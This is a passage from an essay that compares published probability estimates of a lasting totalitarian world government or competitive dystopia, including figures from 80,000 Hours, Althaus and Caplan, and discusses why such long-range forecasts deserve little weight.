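80,000 Hours reaches 0.3 per cent by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries to use it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Changing only the last guess to 50 per cent would raise the result to about 3 per cent.

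80,000 Hours has changed its own estimate by more than that. Althaus reports that its article previously put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the present figure. The organisation says it updated the article in response to feedback. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), also from 80,000 Hours, put the chance at "much less than 1%", which is vague enough to fit either figure. A hundredfold revision without any new event in the world suggests that the exact figure deserves little weight.

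Some of the disagreement is about politics. 80,000 Hours thinks a would-be permanent dictator is unlikely to succeed, partly because it expects other countries to resist. Althaus doubts they would, since autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. He estimates that autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of the world's output, and his rough guess is that they could end up controlling a similar share of the future. He agrees that one totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of the future, and his figure is higher mainly because he counts regimes that control only part of it.

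Caplan's conditional estimates are more useful than his headline number, because they show what would change his mind.

| If, over the next thousand years... | Caplan's chance of a lasting totalitarian world government |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
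| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's figures of 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent if there is only one country imply that he gave world government about a 20 per cent chance, since it would normally reduce the number of countries to one. His 25 per cent covers the last two steps in the forecaster's calculation, that a world government is tyrannical and that it lasts, and falls between her milder figure of 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) and her harsher one of 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). With a 20 per cent chance of world government, her assumptions about competition would make competitive dystopia almost three times as likely as Caplan's tyranny, at 14 per cent against 5. But her figures are invented and have no deadline, so this comparison only shows how to combine the probabilities.

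None of the estimates is for a competitive dystopia alone. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to estimate the chances of both outcomes, with the same deadline and minimum duration. For example, they could estimate the chance that 10,000 years from now most people will be living under a world tyranny that has lasted at least a thousand years, and the chance that most will be living in a competitive dystopia that has lasted at least that long. They would also have to say how bad life must be for a society to count as a competitive dystopia.

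Asking more people for estimates might not help much. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the people who gave them had probably seen one another's numbers. The database also quotes Paul Christiano saying of his own AI risk figures, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

Expertise may not help much either. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* analysed predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with forecast length on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Forming a world state would be the largest change in borders ever, and most of these estimates are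 for much more than 25 years ahead.
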